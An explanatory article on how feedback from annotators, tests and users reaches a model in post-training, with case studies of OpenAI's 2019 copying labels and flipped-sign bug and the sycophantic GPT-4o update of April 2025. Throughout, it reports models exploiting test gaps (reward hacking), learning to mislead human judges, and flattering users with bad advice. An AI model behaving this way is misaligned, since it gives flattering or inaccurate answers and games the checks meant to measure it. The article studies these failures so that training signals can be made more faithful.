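# Keeping the training signal faithful to its target, from data collection to release

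## How feedback travels from people and tests to a released model

Developers first pretrain a large language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions or finish tasks. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, or into an agent that works with tools. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes next, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The score is the *reward*, and whatever produces it is a *grader*.

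Developers use reward to get a certain behaviour, the *intended target*, from a model. Many steps of human work and ordinary software separate that target from a change in the model's weights, and any of these steps can alter the feedback.

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete training recipe from Amazon. The recipe starts with SFT, followed by RL on maths, programming and instruction-following, then three stages of agent tasks, and finally RL against a model of human preferences. The preference stage comes last because its reward is the easiest to game, and putting it last limits how long the model trains on it. The details differ between stages, but the feedback follows a similar enough path in each that one small example can illustrate most of it.

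Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle number of the sorted list, or the average of the two middle numbers if the list has even length. Answer A sorts the list and always returns a single element from the middle, so it gives wrong results for most lists of even length, but it has a comment on every line and a friendly paragraph of explanation. Answer B is a few lines of code with no comments or explanation, but it handles both cases and is the kind of answer the developers want.

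### Collecting a judgement

One source of feedback is a person who compares two answers to a question and picks the better one, producing a record such as "B over A". Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual form, a graded scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Developers typically reduce this to a win or loss before training, deliberately discarding how strong the preference was. A win means only that the person preferred that answer to the alternative shown, so the winning answer may still be wrong.

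An answer's length, formatting and opening words also have unintended effects on annotators' judgments. Speed can too, which is why *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a public site for comparing code from two anonymous models, shows neither answer until both models have finished. The site also runs the code, because people who only read a program often misjudge whether it works. Someone who only reads the two median functions could easily prefer A because it looks more careful.

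Using a model as an annotator brings its own problems. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports on AI annotators that compared solutions to hard programming problems without running them. They picked the correct solution in only 26% to 42% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The wrong solutions came from GPT-4, and a difference in style may explain why the annotators preferred them. One annotator improved from 31% to 71% once it could execute code. The order of the solutions matters too. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to choose between two working solutions and then swapped the order. In the basic set-up, one small model, Qwen3-8B, kept its original choice in 0% of cases, so its labels would reflect the order in which the solutions appeared.

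The second source of feedback is a set of tests, which run an answer's code and return a pass or a fail. Comments don't affect the result. But if the tests happen to include only lists of odd length, A passes along with B.

### Preparing the data

Scripts then convert the raw records from lists of messages into sequences of tokens that a model can train on. A *chat template* adds markers that show whose turn it is, and a *loss mask* selects the tokens the model should learn from, normally the assistant's. In the SFT data of Chang and colleagues, the mask left 27.0 billion of 44.5 billion tokens to train on. A mistake at this stage may not cause a crash, but Lambert warns in *Lecture 2* of a course on the subject that even a minor mismatch between the template and the tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) can break training.

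Length limits cause damage that is harder to notice. Suppose a user's message ends with "for an even number of values, average the middle two", and a script that shortens prompts cuts the message just before that instruction. The record still shows "B over A", but the prompt stored with it no longer contains the reason B was preferred.

Filters also affect which feedback reaches the model. Chang and colleagues kept only programming problems that a strong model could solve at least once, and dropped those that their own model solved in all four attempts. The first filter removes problems whose tests reject every solution, but not problems whose tests accept wrong solutions. The second filter removes those only if their model passes the tests all four times.

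### Fitting a reward model or writing a verifier

Human comparisons cover only the answers that people saw, and RL needs a score for answers nobody has seen yet. Developers therefore fit a *reward model*, a model that learns from the comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for contests between pairs. It gives each answer a score $r$ and sets the probability that B wins as

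$$P(B \text{ beats } A) = \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_B - r_A), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

In words, the chance of winning depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73% and a lead of 3 about 95%. Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, so a score of 7 has no meaning by itself. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise

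$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}),$$

which is large when the rejected answer scores higher and shrinks towards zero as the chosen answer pulls ahead. With only wins and losses on file, a slight preference pushes as hard as a strong one.

Training on comparisons produces a function that assigns a number to any text, but the meaning of that number can change unnoticed. The loss falls whenever some feature separates chosen answers from rejected ones, and that feature can be a habit of commenting every line if annotators kept rewarding it. Chang and colleagues used a public reward model for their last stage and found its scores noisy, since a higher score did not always mean a better response.

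For the median question, developers can skip the reward model and write a *verifier*, a grader that checks an answer against tests or a known solution. The one in *Rufus-Air* takes the last block of Python code in the response, runs it against at most 50 tests, and returns 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise. If a model wrote a correct function and then a second block showing how to call it, the verifier would run only the second block and return 0. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses the common terms for a verifier's errors. A false positive rewards an incorrect solution, and a false negative withholds reward from a correct one. Either error can start in the reference answer or in the program that checks against it, a distinction that *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) draws.

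### From rollouts to new weights

The model in training is the *policy*, a rule that gives every possible output a probability. RL changes its weights $\theta$ so as to raise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average reward over prompts $x$ and the policy's answers $y$. The second is the KL penalty. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference model, usually the policy before RL, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Lambert notes that the penalty has become less common where a program checks the answers, and many teams switch it off.

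The training loop follows a fixed order, which Verma (2026) sets out step by step in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs. A generating program, tuned for speed, takes a typical question and writes several complete answers, called *rollouts*, recording the probability of each token. Chang and colleagues generated 64 rollouts for each of 128 programming problems at a time. The grader scores the rollouts. The training program turns the scores into advantages and uses them to update the weights. Then it copies the new weights to the generating program, and the next batch begins.

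An *advantage* expresses how much better a rollout did than some baseline. A reward of 0.7 could be excellent on a hard problem and poor on an easy one, so group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the rollout's own reward, $\bar r$ is the mean reward of the $G$ rollouts in its group, and $s_r$ is their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are (researchers have since proposed corrections to this formula). The basic policy-gradient update then reads

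$$\Delta\theta \propto A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

The part after $A_i$ is the direction to nudge the weights to make answer $y_i$ more likely. A positive advantage pushes the weights in that direction, a negative one pushes them in the opposite direction, and the size of the advantage sets how strong the push is.

Take four rollouts for the median question, and suppose that the tests either include lists of even length or leave them out:

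| Rollout | Reward, full tests | Advantage | Reward, odd lists only | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handles both cases | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Handles both cases | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Returns the middle element (like A) | 0 | −1.00 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Crashes | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.73 |

Because one kind of test is missing, training reinforces A's mistake instead of discouraging it. The advantages of the other three rollouts also change, even though the grader scored those rollouts correctly.

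Training can drift from its target in this loop even when every score is correct. The program that generates answers may use old weights or compute slightly different probabilities from the training program. In conversations with several turns, reapplying the chat template can change earlier turns without warning, and the model then trains on text that the policy never produced. Chang and colleagues avoid this by passing along the original tokens unchanged. They also excluded from the update any answers that hit the length limit. At first, this removed 11% to 28% of each batch of programming rollouts, and presumably removed long attempts at hard problems more often than other answers. Raising the limit reduced the share to below 0.1%.

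### Evaluating and serving the release

Developers decide what to release using evaluation scores, which measure how a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) performs on a set of test questions. If an evaluation reuses the tests from training, it has the same gaps. For example, a policy that has learned A's shortcut scores perfectly on lists of odd length. Scores also vary by chance. When Chang and colleagues ran one checkpoint twice under the same conditions on a 30-problem maths competition, the scores differed by 4.6 points. Verma describes a comparison in which the ranking on 36 samples changed when the test was run on 500.

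A score can collapse without a comparable loss of ability. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model, describes adding special chat markers to the data for a stage between pretraining and post-training. The model began to emit the markers in its answers, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the evaluation program could no longer find the answers. With ordinary text in place of the markers, it scored 46.02.

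Serving means running the chosen checkpoint in a product, with a chat template, sampling settings, and new software and hardware. If any of these differ from what was used in evaluation, the answers can change even though the weights are the same. Users then click thumbs up or down, or choose between two responses, and in some products this feedback becomes training data for the next model.

### Three questions about a reward

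When a trained model behaves badly, saying that the reward was wrong can mean three things. The developers may have chosen a poor target, the reward may not measure that target, or the optimiser, the part of training that changes the weights, may not have received the reward that the developers designed.

For the median function, whether to favour heavily commented code is a question about the target, and experienced programmers disagree on it. Leaving even-length lists out of the tests is a failure of measurement, because the developers wanted correct code but the tests can pass code that handles those lists wrongly. If the tests are complete but the verifier runs the wrong block of code, the failure is in delivery, because the correct result never reaches the optimiser. The choice of target is largely a matter of ethics and product policy. The main subject here is measurement and delivery,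 which developers can investigate by inspecting data, code and logs.

It can be hard to tell a poor measure from a fault in the training code. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that RL from human feedback (RLHF) made a model better at convincing people without making it better at its tasks. The rate at which people with limited time accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long stories and by 18.3% on programming problems. At face value, this shows that human approval is a poor measure of correctness. But in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough to determine the answer. The reward model was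 not given the story at all. In the programming task, the code truncated about 35% of the prompts.

They reran one of the story experiments with full texts, a newer base model and an instruction to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RL, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they restored the truncation but kept the newer model, accuracy fell to roughly chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the truncation alone cannot account for that pattern. They did not repeat the tests with human judges or the programming experiment. Still, because a third of the prompts were incomplete, the 18.3% is weak evidence about what human approval rewards. Wen's team replied that limited information was part of the design, since real judges also lack the full text. The reward model's missing story is a flaw of measurement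 if it was intended and a flaw of delivery if it was an accident. The code looks the same in both cases, so only a record of what the developers meant could show which it was.

### Random and systematic error

Graders make mistakes, and the harm depends on the pattern of those mistakes as well as their number. *Random error* is unrelated to the answers' content and averages out over many examples, while *systematic error* skews grades in the same direction each time.

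Suppose that of 100 answers to the median question, 50 are right and 20 of the 50 wrong ones make A's mistake. One grader reverses the correct verdict with a probability of 20%, so right answers score 0.8 on average and wrong answers 0.2. The average for A's mistake is uncertain by about 0.13 over ten examples and 0.013 over a thousand, and it settles well below the average for right answers. A second grader tests answers only on lists of odd length. It passes the 50 right answers and the 20 with A's mistake, and fails the other 30. It is also right 80% of the time, but it gives A's mistake 1.0, the same score as a right answer, no matter how many examples it grades.

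Experiments show that RL can tolerate a lot of random error in its rewards. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) deliberately added errors to unit-test rewards. The model's score peaked at 0.892 with 5% false negatives and 5% false positives, and at 0.869 with 30% of each. The peak dropped to 0.781 only at 50% of each, where a verdict carries no information about correctness. Most of these figures come from a single run, so small differences between them mean little.

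*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of such studies, finds that systematic error behaves much like noise when the policy cannot turn it into reward. Overall accuracy is only a rough guide. In one study the synthesis covers, judges that were right at most 81% of the time left a policy worse than it started, while judges at 92% or above improved it. A's shortcut matters in the median example because it is easy to write, so the policy will produce it often and the second grader will reward it each time.

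### Why a wrong signal can train smoothly

In the policy-gradient update, the advantage is the only number that carries information about what the developers want. The calculation is the same whether a reward of 1 came from a correct function, a gap in the tests or a misread file, so the update treats faulty rewards the same as intended ones. The KL penalty does not correct this, because it grows with distance from the reference model whether the change is good or bad.

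The usual dashboard can also hide a fault, because its main curve is the reward, which rises as a policy gets better at exploiting the fault. A consistent fault, such as a missing test, may even produce a smoother curve than honest human ratings, since people disagree with each other. Verma describes a run whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In another run, the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps. Every attempt failed, so every advantage was zero, and for a while that was hard to distinguish from stable training.

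Finding such a fault requires looking at something other than the reward. The ICLR Blogposts team looked at the models' answers. Their first runs had reproduced the published curves, but each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, to about 98% of the questions. The team then checked the code and found the line that cut the stories short.

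## Labelling shortcuts and a flipped sign in OpenAI's 2019 experiment

In September 2019, OpenAI researchers published *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues), an early attempt to train a language model on human comparisons. The paper used much of the method that later chatbots relied on, and it also reports what went wrong. The people who labelled summaries judged them by an easy cue, and the model learned to satisfy it. In a separate run, a coding mistake trained the model to produce the kind of text that OpenAI had told labellers to rate lowest.

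### The set-up

The team started from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and gave it four tasks. Two were about style: continue a passage from a book so that it sounds positive and happy, or so that it is vividly descriptive. The other two were to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Labellers from the company Scale AI saw four outputs for each prompt and picked the best. The reward model was a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer, trained on a four-way version of the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the chance that output $b$ wins is

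$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r_b}}{e^{r_0}+e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}}.$$

About 5,000 of these choices were enough for the style tasks, while the main summary models used 60,000. RL then ran for 2 million rollouts, or about 400 for each human choice in the style tasks.

The optimiser received a reward with the KL penalty already built in:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}.$$

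Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the policy and $\rho$ is the model before RL. The log term, averaged over the policy's outputs, is the KL divergence. In the style tasks, labellers judged only mood or detail, so the team relied heavily on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent. When they removed it in a test with an automatic sentiment score, the model wrote things like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" With the penalty in place, labellers preferred the trained model to the original in 88% of comparisons for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness.

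### Summaries that copy

Labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, which Ziegler and colleagues found worrying. The model was mostly copying whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. The figures for human-written summaries were about 1% and 3%, according to *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI's post about the work.

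The labellers' preference for copying was partly reasonable, because the instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy and didn't mention copying, and copied sentences are usually true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 and 29 of the copying model's summaries were accurate, compared with 6 in each dataset for the original GPT-2. But accuracy doesn't explain why labellers also preferred a baseline that simply copies the first three sentences. This baseline beat the human-written summaries for 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles, although the researchers judged the human-written summaries to be accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI attributed this to labellers wanting to work quickly and following a rule of "if the summary copies, then select it". The researchers inferred this rule from the labellers' choices, without watching anyone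 apply it.

This error was systematic, so collecting more labels of the same kind would only have reinforced the shortcut. The evaluation couldn't reveal it either, because the same workforce produced both the training labels and the 96% figure.

Scale AI mixed in questions with known answers to weed out careless workers, but those questions showed outputs from the original GPT-2, so workers could in principle tell them apart from the real ones as the policy changed. Labels also had to come back within about 30 minutes, because the reward model was retraining as the policy learned, and drops in quality were often discovered only after a run had ended. Agreement between labellers didn't offer much protection either. On Reddit summaries, two labellers picked the same output 46% of the time, but a labeller and a researcher did so only 38% of the time (chance is 25%). A shortcut shared by the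 labellers would produce that pattern, though the gap barely exceeds the margins of error.

Reading the summaries and counting copied sentences revealed the problem. The team proposed collecting labels in batches and checking each batch before training on it. They also suggested asking people to describe what is wrong with a summary, which is harder to do without thinking than picking one of four summaries.

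### Two flipped signs

The second fault came from a refactor, a rewrite of code that should leave its behaviour unchanged. It flipped the sign of the reward and also the sign of the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues remark that flipping the reward would usually give incoherent text, which makes sense if "the reward" means the whole of $R$, penalty included. On that reading there are four possible objectives:

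| Sign of $R$ | Sign of the penalty inside $R$ | Training maximises | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | $\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ | Fluent, high-scoring text |
| Flipped | Correct | $-\mathbb{E}[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ | Gibberish |
| Correct | Flipped | $\mathbb{E}[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ | Gibberish |
| Flipped | Flipped | $-\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ | Fluent, low-scoring text |

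With either flip alone, the penalty becomes a large bonus for writing what the original model would never write. The team scaled $r$ so that scores for the original model's outputs had a standard deviation of 1. A policy that always wrote the same random string of 24 tokens, the length of a continuation, would typically get a bonus of at least $24\beta\ln(50{,}257) \approx 260\beta$, where 50,257 is the size of GPT-2's vocabulary. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value used for news summaries, the bonus is 26 points. That is far more than the policy could gain by changing the mood of its text, so anyone who read a sample would have seen that the run was broken.

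With both flips, the penalty works as intended and only the goal is reversed. Under the correct objective, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

meaning that each text keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. The double flip changes the factor to $e^{-r/\beta}$. Gibberish stays improbable because $\rho$ is still there. Suppose two continuations were equally likely at the start and score +1 and −1. With $\beta = 1$, correct training would make the first about 7.4 times as likely as the second, and the double flip would make the second 7.4 times as likely as the first.

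Labellers for the sentiment task had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative and never choose it. The reward model learned this well and gave explicit text the lowest scores. Because the sign was flipped, the policy soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. In the terms used earlier, delivery failed although measurement worked, so a more accurate reward model would have made the outcome worse.

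A single mistake can produce the same result. If the code wrongly negates $r$ before subtracting the penalty, the objective is exactly the one in the last row. Such slips are easy to make and to overlook. The published paper's formula for the reward model's loss, for example, lacks the minus sign it needs if the loss is to be minimised.

### Stopping the run, or never starting it

The researchers were asleep while the model trained and discovered the problem only after the run had finished. They proposed something like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which lets any worker halt the production line. Such a mechanism would let a labeller stop the run when all four continuations of a harmless passage are explicit. Without it, the labeller can only choose the least bad one, and the developers learn nothing about the run from that choice.

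That depends on someone seeing fresh outputs. In the runs where all the labels came from the original model, no labeller saw the policy's text, so a member of the team would have had to read samples regularly. Logging $r$ separately from $R$ would also help, because under the double flip the number the optimiser is raising goes up while the reward model's own score goes down.

A quick test before training would have caught the bug. It would run a cheerful continuation and a miserable one through the complete reward code and check that the cheerful one gets the higher $R$. The test has to compare $R$ because $r$ had the correct sign throughout. Testing the penalty alone would not have been enough, because when two texts have equal scores, both the correct code and the code with both flips give a lower $R$ to the text whose probability the policy has raised more. A stricter test would make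 one training update and check that the cheerful text has become more likely, which would also catch sign errors later in the computation, such as in the advantage.

Known-order pairs are good for detecting a complete reversal, but they can miss partial corruption. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped a random share of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training comparisons of assistant answers, and trained reward models on the result. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy on pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. At 30%, the smaller of two models still ordered more than 61% of pairs correctly. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers was more sensitive. It halved at about 16% swapped labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. With half the labels swapped, using the reward model to pick the best of as many as 64 answers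 was no better than picking at random, yet the scores it gave the picked answers kept rising as the number of answers increased.

### Checking the labels themselves

For most preference pairs, the only record of the right order is the label, so an audit has to bring in some other judgement. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, compared a reward model before and after training on HH-RLHF. They took two public models from the OpenAssistant project, the second trained on the same data as the first plus HH-RLHF, and had both score every pair. The share of pairs in which the human's choice scored higher rose from 57% to 74%. Even after training on these labels, then, the model contradicted 26% of them. The team also asked GPT-4 Turbo which answer was more helpful or harmless:

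| Reward model's ordering, before → after | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with the human label |
|---|---|---|
| Against the label → with it | 26% | 74% |
| With the label → with it | 48% | 86% |
| Against the label → against it | 18% | 34% |
| With the label → against it | 8% | 47% |

Training clearly taught the reward model some of what Anthropic wanted. Other things equal, a harmless answer scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one before training and 2.09 points higher after it. Where the reward model's scores still contradicted the label, GPT-4 Turbo's ratings usually did too, which suggests that many of these labels are wrong or that the answers are nearly equal in quality. This evidence isn't conclusive, because two language models can share the same bias. GPT-4 Turbo also rated the two answers as equal in 73% of all pairs, so the agreement rates describe only a minority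 of the dataset.

In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, a Google team (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) looked for individual wrong labels in HH-RLHF. They measured the probability a language model gave each label, and how that probability changed when they added a similar labelled pair to the prompt. They flagged about 8,500 records with unusual changes and gave each to Gemini 3.1 Pro, together with the similar record that contradicted it most. Gemini judged 32% of the flagged records to be at fault, compared with 15% of randomly chosen ones. In some of the faulty records, a rater had preferred a harmful answer to a safe refusal.

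The 15% is a rough estimate of the error rate. When the team had models from three companies judge pairs from the test set, all three gave the same answer on only 48%. Repairing the training labels raised accuracy on the test set from 68.45% to 68.96%, with one run for each version. The gain was small, perhaps because the other labels had already outweighed the bad ones in training. A model trained on the unrepaired data matched the wrong label in only 41% of the confirmed errors.

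The same annotator may also rate the same reply differently each time. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found an annotator who had rated one reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the other half, so their inconsistency would not simply average out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. It is not yet known whether removing them produces a better reward model.

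Annotators also can't be relied on to spot a corrupted record. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people chose between two answers and then had to justify their choice, but in 200 trials the page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of the time. A labeller with an Andon cord would probably stop a stream of explicit text, but might well defend a reversed label.

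None of these audits tests directly for a shortcut like copying. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that could find one without anyone guessing it in advance. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small neural network, breaks the difference between two answers into a few recognisable features. A regression then estimates which features are associated with winning, after accounting for length. In votes from users of LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, a refusal lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold text raised it by 19. Paid raters in HH-RLHF, by contrast, marked answers down for going along with violent or illegal requests. Relabelling the LMArena examples in which voters penalised refusals improved a reward model's safety score by 37% without lowering its overall performance.

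Software can still corrupt labels after people or models have supplied them. Wu recounts a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the ratings changed which answer won in nearly half of the examples. Someone found the bug months after release by inspecting the data by hand. An automatic comparison can at least flag suspicious pairs. In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), an independent reward model often disagreed with the preferences in UltraFeedback and in HelpSteer, another popular dataset. Outsiders can run such checks only on labels that developers publish, and Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

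## User ratings and the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. The model praised weak ideas, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, which means telling people what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests. Part of the reward came from ChatGPT's users, who had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on replies to their own questions, whereas the misleading labels in the 2019 experiment came from paid workers.

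The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend. Late on Sunday they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May.

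The rollback only partly fixed the problem. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that the restored version, known internally as GG, dated from late March and was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had indicated this when he complained about "the last couple of" updates. The company didn't return to an earlier version because GG was better at maths, science and coding.

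### Several rewards, one number

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on many reward signals at once. Some concern whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, others whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave) and whether users like it. The optimiser needs a single number, and the simplest way to get one is a weighted sum:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(x,y).$$

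The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, presumably through a reward model that predicts ratings. OpenAI has not published its formula or weights.

One user mockingly asked the updated ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea "has potential". Suppose that during training the policy writes one candid answer to such a question and one flattering answer. The primary reward gives them 0.80 and 0.70, and the predicted user rating is 0.40 and 0.90. These numbers are invented, and the two weights add up to 1:

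| Weight on user ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.70 | Candid |
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.72 | Candid |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.74 | Flattering |

The primary reward still puts the candid answer ahead by 0.10, but it now has too little influence to decide the order. This fits OpenAI's explanation that the changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been restraining sycophancy. GRPO, described earlier, compares answers within a group, so even a narrow lead is enough for training to favor an answer. With only these two answers in the group, the flattering one gets an advantage of +1 and the candid one −1, the reverse of what they got without the ratings.

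If $p$ is the primary reward, $u$ the user rating and $w$ its weight, the flattering answer wins when

$$w\,(u_{\text{flattering}} - u_{\text{candid}}) > (1-w)\,(p_{\text{candid}} - p_{\text{flattering}}).$$

Here that happens once $w$ exceeds about 17%. Changes that look harmless one at a time can also do damage together. If another change to training narrowed the primary reward's gap from 0.10 to 0.05, the threshold would drop to about 9%, and a 10% weight that had passed when tested alone would now reverse the ranking. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them. The April update also included fresher data and changes to memory, and each had looked beneficial by itself.

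A reward with a small weight can therefore still have a large influence, because the spread of its scores matters just as much. Verma warns that a reward with a large variance can dominate a sum unnoticed. *Two is better than one* (2026) describes a case in which one of two rewards dominated the gradient by roughly a factor of ten because they were on different scales. The paper fixes this by standardising each reward within the group before adding them. In the café example, standardising would make both gaps the same size, and user ratings would then need more than half the weight to outweigh the other reward.

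In Verma's comparison on a search agent, however, standardising the rewards gave correctness no more influence than a minor reward, and the agent did worse. Giving the minor rewards only for correct answers worked, but this requires a way to tell which answers are correct, and there is no answer key for a question about a café.

Two checks that would have exposed the flipped signs of 2019 also work here. Before training, developers can use the proposed reward weights to score candid and flattering answers to the same questions, then count how often the flattering answer scores higher. During training, they can log each reward separately, as Verma recommends.

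### Four checks before release

OpenAI's *offline evaluations* ran the new model on fixed sets of questions covering maths, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy, which the Model Spec explicitly discouraged. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that research part of its release process. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, so such a test was feasible.

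*Expert testers* talked to the model and judged how it behaved, a step OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". OpenAI wrote that some testers thought the model "felt" slightly off but were more concerned about tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the candidate too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language, and had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, the testers noticed something that didn't show up in the numbers, and the company overruled them.

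The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm that a malicious user might cause and bad answers in high-stakes conversations about subjects such as suicide or health. They largely did not cover failures such as encouraging a user's poor business plan, because that user is not malicious. OpenAI also had evaluations of hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release.

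In the *A/B test*, OpenAI gave a small number of users the new model and compared their thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of responses and usage with those of other users. Several candidates had reached this stage after scoring well on intelligence and safety. One, which staff called HH, stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI released HH and has since called that the wrong decision.

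### Why the A/B test added so little

The new reward raised the probability of answers that users would approve of, and the A/B test then asked whether users approved. A good result was likely whether the model had become more useful or merely more flattering. Bayes' rule shows how little such a result can add:

$$\frac{P(\text{flattering} \mid \text{result})}{P(\text{useful} \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{flattering})}{P(\text{useful})} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{flattering})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{useful})}.$$

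Suppose the two explanations start out equally likely, and users would favour the update 90% of the time under either. The last fraction is then 1, so the odds don't change, however many users take part. Now suppose an expert tester would object to 60% of flattering updates and 20% of useful ones. A single objection then raises the probability of flattery from 50% to 75%. By this reasoning, OpenAI gave the most weight to the evidence that was least able to distinguish the two explanations.

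The A/B test also added to the pressure towards flattery. Training had already favoured answers that users would like, and OpenAI then picked the one users liked most from a handful of candidates. If the candidates differed in how much they flattered people, that choice would tend to favour the most flattering one.

Experiments suggest that flattery can inflate return visits as well as ratings, even though people could enjoy a compliment and still stop using a chatbot that gave them bad advice. Cheng and colleagues (2026), writing in *Science*, had people discuss real conflicts from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right, less willing to repair the relationship, and more eager to keep using the model. Across three experiments with 2,405 participants in all, a single sycophantic interaction cut willingness to apologise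 or resolve the conflict by up to 28%, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*.

The team also tested the same content in a more neutral tone, which made no difference. "So it's really about what the AI tells you about your actions," co-author Cinoo Lee said in WTOP News' *AI is giving bad advice to flatter its users* (2026). This matters for vibe checks because a tester who notices only gushing language could approve a model that endorses the same bad decisions in a neutral tone.

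### How much of the flattery came from ratings

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". It has not published an experiment that trains the same update without the thumbs reward. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams who examined HH concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. In research described in MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, models mirrored a user's views more only if they could accurately infer those views from the conversation.

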